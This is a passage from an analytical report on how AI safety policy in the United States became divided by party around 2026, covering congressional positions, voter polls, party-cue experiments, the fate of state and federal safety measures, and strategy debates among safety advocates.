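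Some Republican partners remain. Ricketts kept his seat, but Public First can claim little credit because cryptocurrency groups spent $13.5 million against his opponent. Leading the Future, the industry network, spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, a Republican who co-sponsored the kill switch bill and wants the government to be able to shut down dangerous models.

Donors now have more reason to fund partisan spending, because the groups that attacked Republicans can advertise a perfect record, unlike the network that tried to win Republicans over. Hashim and Irwin predicted before the election that Leading the Future would return in 2028 with a "much more partisan" plan. If the industry backs mostly Republicans and the safety groups back mostly Democrats, voters and legislators will find it easier to treat AI safety as a Democratic cause.

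Democrats have begun to claim AI safety as their issue. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argued that voters had endorsed guardrails and that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. But Democrats won on very different platforms. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, describe some who want moratoria on data centers, some who want audits of frontier models, and some who would start with disclosure rules that California and New York already have. These differences leave room for alliances with Republicans on particular bills, even if campaign money becomes more partisan.

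## How far voters and members of Congress divide by party

Democrats and Republicans in Congress disagree about AI much more than their voters do. In June 2026, most Republican members with a known position viewed AI favorably, while most Democrats were critical of it. In polls that year, majorities of both parties' voters wanted more regulation, although Democrats wanted it more. Some of the voters' answers changed after Trump replaced Biden, which suggests party loyalty is beginning to affect them.

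### Congress

Anusha Mathur, a journalist at NOTUS, used public statements and AI-related bills to build a database of where members of Congress stand on AI. Mathur found enough to classify 256 members, just under half of Congress, as positive, critical or mixed. Among them, nearly 70% of Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of Democrats were critical, while less than 15% of each party took the opposite view.

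Members usually counted as critical if they had sponsored a bill for more AI safeguards or made skeptical remarks, and as positive if they wanted deregulation to advance AI. Mathur's example of a skeptical remark came from Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, who said that without new rules AI would let the executive branch trample on Americans' privacy. One positive example was an article by Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, in favor of faster permits for AI infrastructure. Neither example concerns catastrophic risk. A member could want both faster permits for data centers and mandatory tests for frontier models, so the database measures general attitudes to AI and is at best a rough guide to views on AI safety.

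Mathur called the method "inherently subjective" and emailed every member to check the result. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 more sent statements. Staff for Democrats on the critical list objected that the label was too simple, and Mathur moved a dozen of these members to the mixed group. One was Dave Min of California, who had told a roundtable he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not deal with AI. After the email, his office sent a statement that also praised the "tremendous innovation" AI was producing. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to very positive.

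Without the dozen corrections, nearly 70% of Democrats would be counted as critical, about the same as the share of Republicans counted as positive. It is debatable which count is more accurate, since the original relies on what members said unprompted and the corrected one relies partly on what their press staff said after seeing the label. The protests suggest that many Democrats did not want a reputation for being against AI. NOTUS mentions campaign donations and worries about China as possible reasons.

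The database may also make Congress look more divided than it is. The members Mathur could not classify have said little about AI and probably have weaker views on it.

### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Some of the division is older than the fights over AI safety. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16, in the year that ChatGPT made AI a familiar subject.

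Officials from the two parties disagreed more about what the government should do about AI than about what AI would do, which fits Republicans' usual wariness of regulation. Jacobson and colleagues had found a similar gap on regulation among state legislators in late 2021, when there were hardly any party cues on AI.

A gap of around 30 points on regulation is thus what one would expect from elected officials without partisan coding. The gap in Congress is wider, though NOTUS measured something different. The change in 2023 also shows that Republican officials could move a long way toward regulation in a short time when their party had not told them which side to take.

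### What voters want

The most useful recent poll is from the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives its main results. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,320 adults surveyed between June 16 and July 19, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has figures from October. Three other polls deal with danger or with the government's priorities. They are a Fox News poll of May 15–18, 2026, an Economist/YouGov poll of September 18–21 reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and a 2025 survey described in Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key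 issue*. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, asked about reviewing models before release, according to Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

| View | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are "very serious" | YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 80% | 58% | 22 |
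| There should be more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release | Miami Herald | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Cobb County Courier | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| Protecting the public interest should come first | Fox News | 83% | 77% | 6 |

Democrats are more worried than Republicans on every question, but most Republicans agree with them on all but one. AP-NORC began its interviews ten days after Trump called the danger of AI a hoax, and more than half of Republicans still said AI was moving too fast.

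The wording of the question seems to affect the size of the gap between the parties. Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount. Democrats who disliked Trump had an extra reason to answer "too little", and loyal Republicans had a reason to answer "about right", as 31% of Republicans did. Navigator measured how many people want more regulation, which is less of a judgment on the administration, and found a gap nine points smaller.

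Republicans and Democrats agreed most on broad goals. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. That goal is easy to endorse because the question mentions no tradeoffs. The question about reviewing models is better evidence because it describes a specific policy, one that resembles Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's testing bill.

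Voters also divide less than Congress over whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. When Annenberg asked about this in February and March, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose the federal government, and 15% of each party chose the states. A third of all respondents were unsure. These answers do not show support for preemption, because someone can want the federal government to lead without wanting it to override state laws.

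### Extinction and China

*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether the United States should slow down to reduce the risk if that meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead over China.

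In AP-NORC's results, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries such as China highly important (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A Republican voter can therefore take the danger of AI seriously and still oppose a slowdown. More evidence of danger would be unlikely to persuade such a voter, who would be easier to persuade with a plan that also applied to China.

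In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. The parties have argued about international agreements for decades, and that disagreement seems to have extended to AI.

The two questions on danger in the table gave very different gaps, 7 points in 2025 and 24 in September 2026. The pollsters asked different things, so the difference does not show that Trump's posts drove the parties apart, even though YouGov began interviewing four days after them. "Very serious" measures how strongly people feel, and AI's risks include lost jobs and scams as well as extinction. A Republican who believes that AI may one day threaten humanity could still choose a milder answer than "very serious" about its risks in general.

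### Subtracting the gaps

Two sources allow a rough numerical comparison between Congress and the public. NOTUS sorted members of Congress by whether they were positive or critical about AI. The closest match for voters is a question Annenberg asked the same summer, on whether AI would have a positive or negative impact on the United States over the next ten years.

| | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
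|---|---|---|---|
| Members positive about AI | nearly 70% | under 15% | about 55 |
| Voters who expect a positive impact | 22% | 15% | 7 |
| Members critical of AI | under 15% | nearly 60% | about 45 |
| Voters who expect a negative impact | 36% | 41% | 5 |

The gap between the parties is wider among members of Congress than among voters, by 48 points for positive views and 40 points for negative ones. On this measure, the parties in Congress are many times further apart than their voters. The five-point difference among voters is within the poll's margin of error, so it might not exist.

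Members of Congress probably are more divided by party than voters, but the numbers are too rough to show much else. Annenberg asked people to predict AI's effects and let them answer that good and bad effects would be equal, which 35% did. Mathur judged members by their speeches and bills, and a politician who speaks publicly about AI usually has a position to argue. Both methods make Congress look more divided relative to voters.

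The choice of question matters even more. Mathur often counted support for regulation as a critical view, so Annenberg's question on regulation is arguably the better match for that group. Voters' party gap on that question is 22 points, and subtracting it from 45 leaves 23, a little over half the earlier figure.

On regulation, the mismatch between voters and members of Congress is mostly among Republicans. Among Democrats, 80% of voters said the government had done too little, and nearly 60% of members were critical of AI. Among Republicans, 58% of voters said the government had done too little, and under 15% of members were critical of AI. Some Republican members may like AI and still want rules for it, as Jay Obernolte does, so the real gap is probably smaller. Even so, a Republican who backed a testing bill would find more support among the party's voters than among colleagues in Congress.

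### What changed with the presidency

The gap between Republicans and Democrats in worry about AI had closed by 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while the share of Republicans fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025.

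Opinions of the government changed faster. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares 2024, when Biden was president, with February 2026. These are the shares with little or no confidence in each group:

| | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
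| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

A Democrat who trusted Biden's agencies more than Trump's could answer differently in 2026 without changing any opinion about AI, because the question is partly about who is in office. Respondents could also judge Trump's policy, since he had revoked the reporting rules for frontier models. Republicans had equally ordinary reasons to become more confident.

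The change in views of companies is harder to explain in this way. The parties were one point apart in 2024 and 12 points apart two years later, although most of the leading companies were the same. Democrats may have reacted to technology executives' support for Trump, including their appearance at his inauguration. That would be close to partisan coding, because people would be judging the companies by their political allies. But the companies' products and conduct also changed over those two years, and two surveys cannot separate these causes.

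From December 2024, Republicans supported further development of AI more than Democrats did, according to a daily survey reported in *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2024). Jones has surveyed 11 new people a day since April 2024, and 8,551 had answered by the end of May 2026. Over that period, average support fell from 0.99 to 0.46 on a scale from −3 to +3, so the public remained mildly favorable.

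That was a month after Trump won the election, before he had taken office or changed any AI policy. Jones suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful new technology when their own party is in power. The idea fits Pew's results, but the evidence for it is thin. The respondents are paid volunteers from the online platform Prolific, not a random sample of Americans. Only 11 people respond each day, so each month's figure for one party comes from a small group.

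### Company reputations

The Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of company reputations, shows a similar change for some AI companies. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in the May 2026 ranking (Axios, 2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. John Gerzema, the chief executive of The Harris Poll, said big technology companies had appealed more to the left for a decade, but the AI companies, except for Anthropic, had now moved to the right.

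Three months of attacks by the administration had not made Anthropic's reputation partisan. The gap between the parties was one point, and the company ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. This suggests that Republicans do not take their opinion of AI companies mainly from Trump, who publicly attacked Anthropic in February, though many of them may not have noticed the contract dispute.

### Which party voters trust

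Two polls from September 2026 seem to conflict on whether either party has an advantage on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters surveyed on September 16–17 and 20. A week later, AP-NORC found the parties almost level. 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party, and 39% trusted neither. Most of the rest trusted both equally.

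Both results can be right. AP-NORC let people reject both parties, and 56% preferred neither. If a pollster offers only two choices, those people have to pick a party or say they are unsure. If that 56% had split 60 to 40 in favor of Democrats, the Democrats' lead would have grown from two points to 13 without anyone changing their mind. Rasmussen's public summary gives no figure for the advantage it found, so there is no way to check how much of the difference between the polls comes from the choices offered.

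The two pollsters also interviewed different groups. Rasmussen surveyed likely voters, and in autumn 2026 many of the people most eager to vote were Democrats. Its polls also showed Democrats ahead on national security, usually a Republican strength, and its midterm forecast had them ahead by eight points. A party that leads on nearly everything will also lead on AI, even if few voters know what it would do about AI.

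AP-NORC's result is better evidence of partisan coding because it shows how many people have not linked the issue to a party. Ortutay and Sanders reported that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better on AI, and that roughly three in ten in each party trusted neither. Although 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, that disapproval had not turned into trust in Democrats. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher, told the Associated Press that she was frustrated by the president's opposition to regulation, but she did not expect Democrats to do better.

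### Polls by groups with a position

Several organizations that publish AI polls have an interest in the results. The AI Policy Institute wants stricter rules, and Navigator Research advises progressives on how to present their policies. Their figures are nonetheless similar to those from Annenberg's academic survey, in which even more Democrats, and nearly as many Republicans, were dissatisfied with the current level of regulation. This suggests the sponsors did not greatly distort the main finding.

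Polls that ask more selective questions warrant more caution. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticized a survey on AI and the cost of living by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, because the survey's last slide showed that its purpose was to find which messages about AI increase "support for Democrats". Such a poll can measure opinion accurately, but it is designed to find the arguments that work best for one side. ITIF, a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, has its own reasons to discredit the survey.

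The Institute for Family Studies had campaigned against preemption before it polled voters about it. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, surveyed almost 6,200 people, mostly in six states chosen for their elections or their AI laws. In the survey, 62% of voters wanted states to be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes. About 70% supported major fines for companies if an AI system gave instructions to a terrorist or went rogue and shut down a power plant, and nearly the same share did if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. This small difference is informative despite the institute's campaigning, because Republican politicians have talked far more about chatbots harming teenagers than about AI shutting down power plants.

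Toscano and Stone say they worded every question as neutrally as possible, and the questions they describe seem mostly fair. But their data don't fully support their conclusions. They write that no pro-AI position wins votes for elected officials, although their results show that Republicans in Democratic states favored Republican candidates who supported preemption.

### Experiments on party cues

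Polls taken at different times cannot separate the effect of a party cue from the effects of other events between them. An experiment like Ma and Miles's on trade could isolate that effect if researchers told a random half of respondents that Trump or one of the parties opposed a safety rule. No published experiment appears to have done this for testing frontier models, requiring safety frameworks or slowing AI development.

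In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) surveyed a representative sample of Americans. They randomly varied what a message about AI said and who delivered it, then measured support for regulation. The messages covered racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, but not catastrophic risk. Race and jobs already divide the parties, so even a strong effect from these messages might not carry over to AI safety.

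In an experiment within Toscano and Stone's survey, each respondent learned that either the Democrat or the Republican in their district held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that person. Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state AI laws hurt Republican candidates in the states Trump won most heavily, even among voters on their own side.

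That result suggests that a Republican label does not make preemption popular with Republican voters. But the experiment measured how a policy changes people's views of a candidate, not how a politician changes their views of a policy, which is how a party cue works. People are also poor judges of what would change their vote, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge.

In the same survey, respondents rated quotations from Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen, David Sacks, Josh Hawley and Pope Leo XIV. Toscano and Stone removed the names to avoid bias, so the survey could not test whether cues from the speaker affected the answers. Without knowing that the words were Hawley's, 44% of voters agreed that AI works against "the working man". Showing his name to a random half would have measured its effect on agreement.

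Other experiments bring parties into the subject of AI without attaching them to a policy:

- *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told some respondents about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans. It then measured whether they wanted regulation to focus on safety or innovation, and whether they would support an immediate ban on developing powerful AI. The party was the one misusing AI, not the one proposing the rule.
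- DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the respondent's party made it 28% less persuasive.
- *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered experiment that ran from August to November 2026, asked people to think about a part of their identity, such as their economic position, before they gave their views on policy. The policies concerned inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination.

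DiGiuseppe and Robison's result is the most relevant to the administration's attacks on "woke AI". It shows that one sentence about partisan bias can make people less willing to believe a machine that corrects them. A similar sentence about an AI safety researcher might have the same effect, but people may respond differently to human experts.

The effect of Trump's "hoax" posts on his own voters is a guess, because no one has tested it directly. In AP-NORC's poll, 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, so many did not fully adopt his view, but that share could have been higher before he spoke. Republicans were not turning against regulation earlier in the year. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of Republicans who said the government had done too little rose from 53% in late winter to 58% in summer, a change small enough to be chance.

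## Whether partisan coding has made safety policy harder to pass or keep

Partisan coding could stop legislators from passing a safety rule, or it could give a later government a reason to remove one. The table covers the main measures from 2023 to 2026, including two Republican attempts to block state AI laws. Those attempts faced many of the same obstacles as the safety bills.

| Measure | Legal form | Sponsors' party | Party split of the vote | Adopted? | In force in December 2026? |
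|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order (2023) | Executive order | Democratic | No vote | Yes | No, Trump revoked it |
| AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Federal office | Democratic | No vote | Yes | Yes, under a new name |
| SB 1047, California (2024) | State bill | Democratic | Assembly 48–16, with two Republicans among the yes votes; Senate 30–9, with nine Republicans in the chamber | No, Newsom vetoed it | No |
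| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | Part of a federal budget bill | Republican | Senate removed it 99–1 | No | No |
| SB 53, California (2025) | State law | Democratic | Senate 29–8; at least two of ten Republicans did not vote no | Yes | Yes |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | State law | Democratic | Senate 58–1, Assembly 119–22; at least 17 of 22 Republican senators voted yes | Yes, after Hochul weakened it | Law, but duties start in January 2027 |
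| Trump's order against state AI laws (2025) | Executive order | Republican | No vote | Yes | Yes |
| HB 286, Utah (2026) | State bill | Republican | Unanimous in committee, no final vote | No | No |
| Trump's order on model review (2026) | Executive order | Republican | No vote | Yes | Yes |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models (2026) | Letter from the Commerce Department | Republican | No vote | Yes | No, the department lifted them after 18 days |
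| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | State law | Democratic | Broad support, by one account | Yes | Signed in July |
| Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill | Federal bill | Both | No floor vote | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Both | No floor vote | No | No |

All the measures in the table drew national attention. The table omits bills that died quietly in committee and any that legislators decided not to introduce, so it may understate how often party politics stopped a rule.

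### Keeping a rule

Biden's order is the only safety measure in the table that ended because the other party took power. Trump could have closed the AI Safety Institute just as easily, but his administration kept it.

The administration did remove the vocabulary. In March 2025, according to the German Marshall Fund, the National Institute of Standards and Technology told partner scientists to delete "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". Three months later, the AI Safety Institute lost the word "safety" from its name but went on testing models. This is close to the check for coding suggested at the start, with the roles reversed, since Republican officials accepted much the same work under a different label.

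Biden's order required AI companies to report on their most powerful models, and that requirement did not survive in any form. Republican hostility to the order is part of the reason, but a Republican president who disliked regulation might have ended the requirement whoever had created it.

The three state laws have all lasted, but none of the three states has changed party control since passing its law, so nobody knows whether a Republican governor and legislature would keep one. The laws have also survived federal opposition. Broadband Breakfast reported that the privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, argues that no president or agency can erase a state AI law.

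Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, thinks the California and New York laws narrowly escaped. If the moratorium had passed, she wrote, they "would have been erased before they ever took effect". That was true of the House version, but under the Senate version California could have kept its law by giving up new broadband money.

### Passing a rule in Congress

The argument that partisan coding hurt safety policy in Congress starts with the change of mood after 2024. In NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, Seth Magaziner, the Rhode Island Democrat who said that cooperation had ground to a halt, said Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term "really set things back in Congress". Magaziner has an obvious partisan reason to blame Trump, but Vince Fong, a California Republican, described Trump as the strongest voice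 on why America must lead in AI and called his leadership "critical". If members look to the president in this way, a post from him can change what they are willing to support.

Congress passed no frontier safety law in 2023 or 2024, when the parties were cooperating on the issue, so its failure to pass one since then doesn't show that partisan coding has made such laws harder to pass.

Partisan coding may have stopped bills that would otherwise have followed the House task force's report. Congress often takes years to turn a report into a statute, and the task force finished its report in December 2024, a month before Trump took office. The history of the FRONTIER Act partly supports this explanation. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the task force, introduced the frontier bill with a Democrat nineteen months after the report, but it never reached the floor. Nobody can say how much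 faster it would have moved under a president who wanted it.

It is just as hard to say why the Senate leaders' talks failed, because Trump's "hoax" posts and the dispute over testing came in the same weeks.

### Passing a rule in the states

The best evidence that party pressure stopped a safety bill comes from Utah, where HB 286 stalled within days of the White House memo. The direct loss was small because frontier developers already had to publish safety frameworks in California, and most offer the same models everywhere. The political loss was probably larger. Utah would have been the first Republican state with a frontier safety law, which would have made it harder to call such laws Democratic. The memo may also have discouraged Republicans in other states from trying to pass one.

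Party loyalty explains much less of what Democrats did. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported the New York governor's changes under the headline "Hochul guts the RAISE Act". If legislators and governors were only following party labels, both bills should have met little resistance.

Research on earlier state laws supports the same conclusion. Jacobson and colleagues cite a study by Parinandi and others in which one-party control of a state did not seem to explain whether it adopted AI legislation, while unemployment and inflation explained it better. But that study covers laws from before 2023, few of which dealt with catastrophic risk. All three states with frontier AI laws are run by Democrats.

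### What would remain without party labels

Suppose that nobody in Congress knew which party favored AI safety. Several obstacles would still be there.

One reason for Republicans' caution is a general dislike of regulation. "The less government is involved in this, the better," Tom McClintock, a California Republican, told NOTUS. That is an old conservative view that could apply to almost any industry. Another reason is competition with China, which Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, treated as central to the issue. A third is money. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that AI companies' election spending "obviously" affected members of Congress, and that it helped explain Democrats' caution too.

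The dispute over preemption would also remain. When Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page draft in June 2026, House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. Few people could have read the whole draft that quickly, so some opponents were probably reacting to a signal about the bill rather than to its full text. But the signal concerned a specific provision, the three-year freeze on state laws, and one of the bill's two sponsors was a Democrat.

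However, these causes are more closely tied to party than they look. Republican voters care more than Democrats about staying ahead of China, so the same argument about China affects the parties to different degrees. Views on preemption also depend partly on who holds power in Washington.

The fear that the United States will lose its AI lead to China is also easier to answer for some policies than others. Trahan calls the argument "debunked" because California's law has been in force since January 2026 and many of the leading AI companies are still based in the state. This is evidence against the claim that any rule would surrender the lead. It isn't much evidence about the effects of a slowdown, because requiring companies to publish a safety framework hardly slows them down.

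The cases support a fairly limited claim that partisan coding has made safety policy harder to pass or keep. It probably caused Utah to lose its law and contributed to the loss of the federal reporting duty. In Congress, it added to obstacles that had already been enough to stop a bill. It does not explain the veto of SB 1047 or the weakening of the RAISE Act.

### The votes needed in 2027

Party labels could matter more in the next Congress, because a safety bill might come close to passing for the first time. Democrats will have 56 votes in the Senate, counting two independents who caucus with them. They have won 260 House seats and could win up to two more in Louisiana's two runoffs.

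In the House, a bill needs 218 votes if every member votes, so Democrats could lose 42 of their own and still pass one without Republicans. In the Senate, they need 60 votes to end a filibuster, so they would need the votes of four of the 44 Republicans.

Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so Democrats would need votes from 11 Republican senators (a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate) and 28 to 30 Republican representatives (about a sixth of those in the House).

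All these figures hold only if no Democrat defects. If three senators on the Democratic side rejected a bill as too weak, its sponsors would need seven Republicans instead of four to end a filibuster.

Finding four Republicans seems possible. Josh Hawley has sponsored a mandatory testing bill. Mike Rounds and Todd Young helped run the Senate's AI forums in 2023, and both will still be senators. Pete Ricketts won his race with help from a safety super PAC. John Thune and Ted Cruz have worked on a draft that might have let the government block a model, though both would presumably want preemption in return. Of these senators, only Hawley has committed to anything like the strictest proposals.

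Finding eleven votes would be harder. A veto would be the clearest party cue a president can give, and every Republican who voted to override it would be openly defying Trump. Partisan coding may therefore matter little for the first four votes but a great deal for the other seven.

The alternative is for Trump to sign. The day after the landslide election, Hashim suggested that Trump might do so because he hates losing and may turn on the advisers who shaped his AI policy. Hashim also thought AI companies may soften their opposition because they expect to deal with a Democratic president after 2028. This was an early guess, and Trump also has reasons to refuse, including his own claim that the danger is a hoax.

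Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to put independent evaluators inside the largest labs, make companies report near misses, and let the government order specific fixes or pause a model. She says the original bill's requirements, once the most that Democrats could hope for, are now "table stakes". A stricter bill should keep more Democrats' support, but each addition could lose the sponsors Republican votes they need.

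### The case for taking sides

Most AI safety advocates have treated partisanship as something to avoid. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argued that they had misunderstood how it affects popular issues. Lovely wrote that taking up a popular position makes a politician look better without making the position look worse.

Lovely's examples come from other subjects. Trump backed down over tariffs and over what Lovely calls the occupation of Minneapolis after intense partisan criticism of each. Republican attacks on Biden's border policy did not make Biden want a looser border. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock's license plate cameras, many people on the right posted that they disliked Sanders but agreed with him.

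Lovely applies this to Trump, who will be president for two more years and may be the only person who could bring about a pause in frontier AI development. Influencing him would take enormous public attention, and many people with large audiences are partisans. Lovely therefore wants safety groups to welcome partisan allies, including those on the right, and would also fund right-wing groups concerned about AI.

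Lovely's examples are suggestive, but they are few and were chosen to make a point. Voters could also see what tariffs did to prices, whereas they cannot see a catastrophe that a safety rule prevented. A president who ignores the risk may therefore face no political consequences until it is too late for them to make a difference.

Trump's record on AI is mixed evidence. He responded to public alarm in September 2026 with insults rather than concessions, although much of that alarm came from company executives, not Democrats. His real change of course, the June order on reviewing models, came after the discovery of what Mythos could do to computer systems, and partisan pressure seems to have had little to do with it.

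Lovely's argument also depends on the policy being popular. Government review of advanced models is more clearly popular than a slowdown that might let other countries get ahead, so the argument is stronger for a testing law than for the pause that Lovely hopes Trump will order.

Lovely also doubts that a donor who funds Democrats will alienate Republican groups, since corporations routinely give to both parties. The exception is a donor famous for being partisan, such as George Soros or Charles Koch. Some AI safety donors may already be in that position. Cruz wrote a letter focused on Open Philanthropy's grants, and the president has called Anthropic a radical left company.

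### Laws that one party passes

A law passed by one party alone could be repealed when that party loses power, although a statute is much harder to remove than an executive order like Biden's.

The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, has survived even though it passed in 2010 without a Republican vote. In 2017 Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress but failed to repeal it. They only cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero. By then millions of people had insurance through the law and would have noticed losing it. An AI safety law would have fewer visible beneficiaries, so its repeal might meet less opposition.

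An unfriendly administration could also leave a law in place but not carry it out. A president who saw AI safety as a Democratic obsession could put the FRONTIER Act's rules in the hands of someone who did very little. Even if one party could pass a law alone, the law might therefore not work for long. That is a serious weakness if the danger grows every year, because a policy that operates only under one party leaves gaps of at least four years.

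### The case for staying out of party politics

The older advice is to keep both parties involved from the start. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, draws this advice from the history of climate policy. The fossil fuel lobby spent decades telling Republicans that climate action was a package of left-wing causes. When activists attached other causes to climate action, Republicans who might have been persuaded took this as confirmation. The essay concludes that bipartisanship is an "unstable equilibrium" that opponents will keep trying to upset, so advocates need champions in both parties and reasons that make sense to each side on its own terms.

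That fits what happened to Biden's order, which included equity provisions. It also fits what Jacobson and colleagues found in the states, where early cooperation depended on people who worked to preserve it.

A reader replying to *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* objected to turning away willing allies on the left to court a right that, in the reader's view, ignores both present and future harms. That view of the right is unfair to Hawley and to Steve Bannon, who signed a call to ban superintelligence. But the reader has a point about allies, because advocates who avoid every cause with a Democratic following would have to keep their distance from many of the people who already agree with them.

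Some advocates recommended keeping AI safety out of the news, because Congress sometimes passes modest bills on subjects nobody is fighting about. By the autumn of 2026 this was no longer possible, because the president was posting about AI risk and Democrats were running ads on technology.

Another rule of thumb was to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. The FRONTIER Act and Hawley's testing bill both have such sponsors, but neither got a floor vote. Sponsors from both parties may be necessary in a Senate with a filibuster, but they are not enough when party leaders are unwilling.

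In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, describes political money as possible insurance against a destructive 2028 primary season that pulls both parties toward crude populism. But Leicht warns that money that flows "too narrowly and visibly" stirs up opponents, and says that heavy industry spending had already led some candidates to stop talking about AI. The remedy is to support a wide range of candidates in both parties. Public First tried something like this in 2026, and most of the best-known Republicans it supported lost in the Democratic wave. Those losses were bad luck more than a failure of the idea, though donors may disagree.

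Advocates can use presidential primaries to influence both parties without choosing between them. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, another LessWrong essay, argues that a president who took the danger seriously could easily slow development and impose safety measures, so advocates should put some effort into influencing who gets nominated. In practice, the work has started in one party. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported that, ten days after the midterms, a Democratic group began a push to answer voters' worries about AI before 2028. If nobody makes a similar effort among Republicans, the result will be partisan even if advocates did not intend it.

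Lovely and the defenders of bipartisanship both want allies on the right, but they disagree about how Republican politicians react when Democrats attack them over AI safety. Lovely thinks the attacks make these politicians afraid of being on the unpopular side, while the defenders of bipartisanship expect the politicians and their voters to hold their position more firmly. Both reactions surely happen, and no published research shows which is more common on AI safety.

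### Did safety advocates cause the backlash?

Critics inside and outside the AI safety movement have blamed its advocates for their own troubles. They usually accuse advocates of placing funded fellows in Congress, pushing SB 1047 before the public was ready, and spending heavily on elections. Defenders respond that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would have organized against regulation anyway.

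The order of events shows that safety advocates did not provoke all of the industry's political spending. Public First started months after Leading the Future and in response to it, so safety groups' election spending cannot have created the industry's network. Ben Horowitz announced his firm's plan to back candidates two months before Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The cryptocurrency investors who provided the model for Leading the Future were not responding to an AI safety movement.

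Companies have also fought rules that safety advocates did not write. xAI sued over Colorado's law on discrimination and Minnesota's ban on fake sexual images. Some industry network would probably have appeared without SB 1047, though perhaps later and with less money.

It is less obvious why the industry's allies chose safety advocates as their main enemy. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht notes that David Sacks's attacks on effective altruists puzzled many people, since other groups are more openly hostile to technology. Leicht thinks the moratorium fight of July 2025 suggests an explanation, which is that the tech right prefers fights it can win. It withdrew early from that fight, once the public started paying attention and defeat looked likely, and anger at the moratorium faded before people had settled on anyone to blame.

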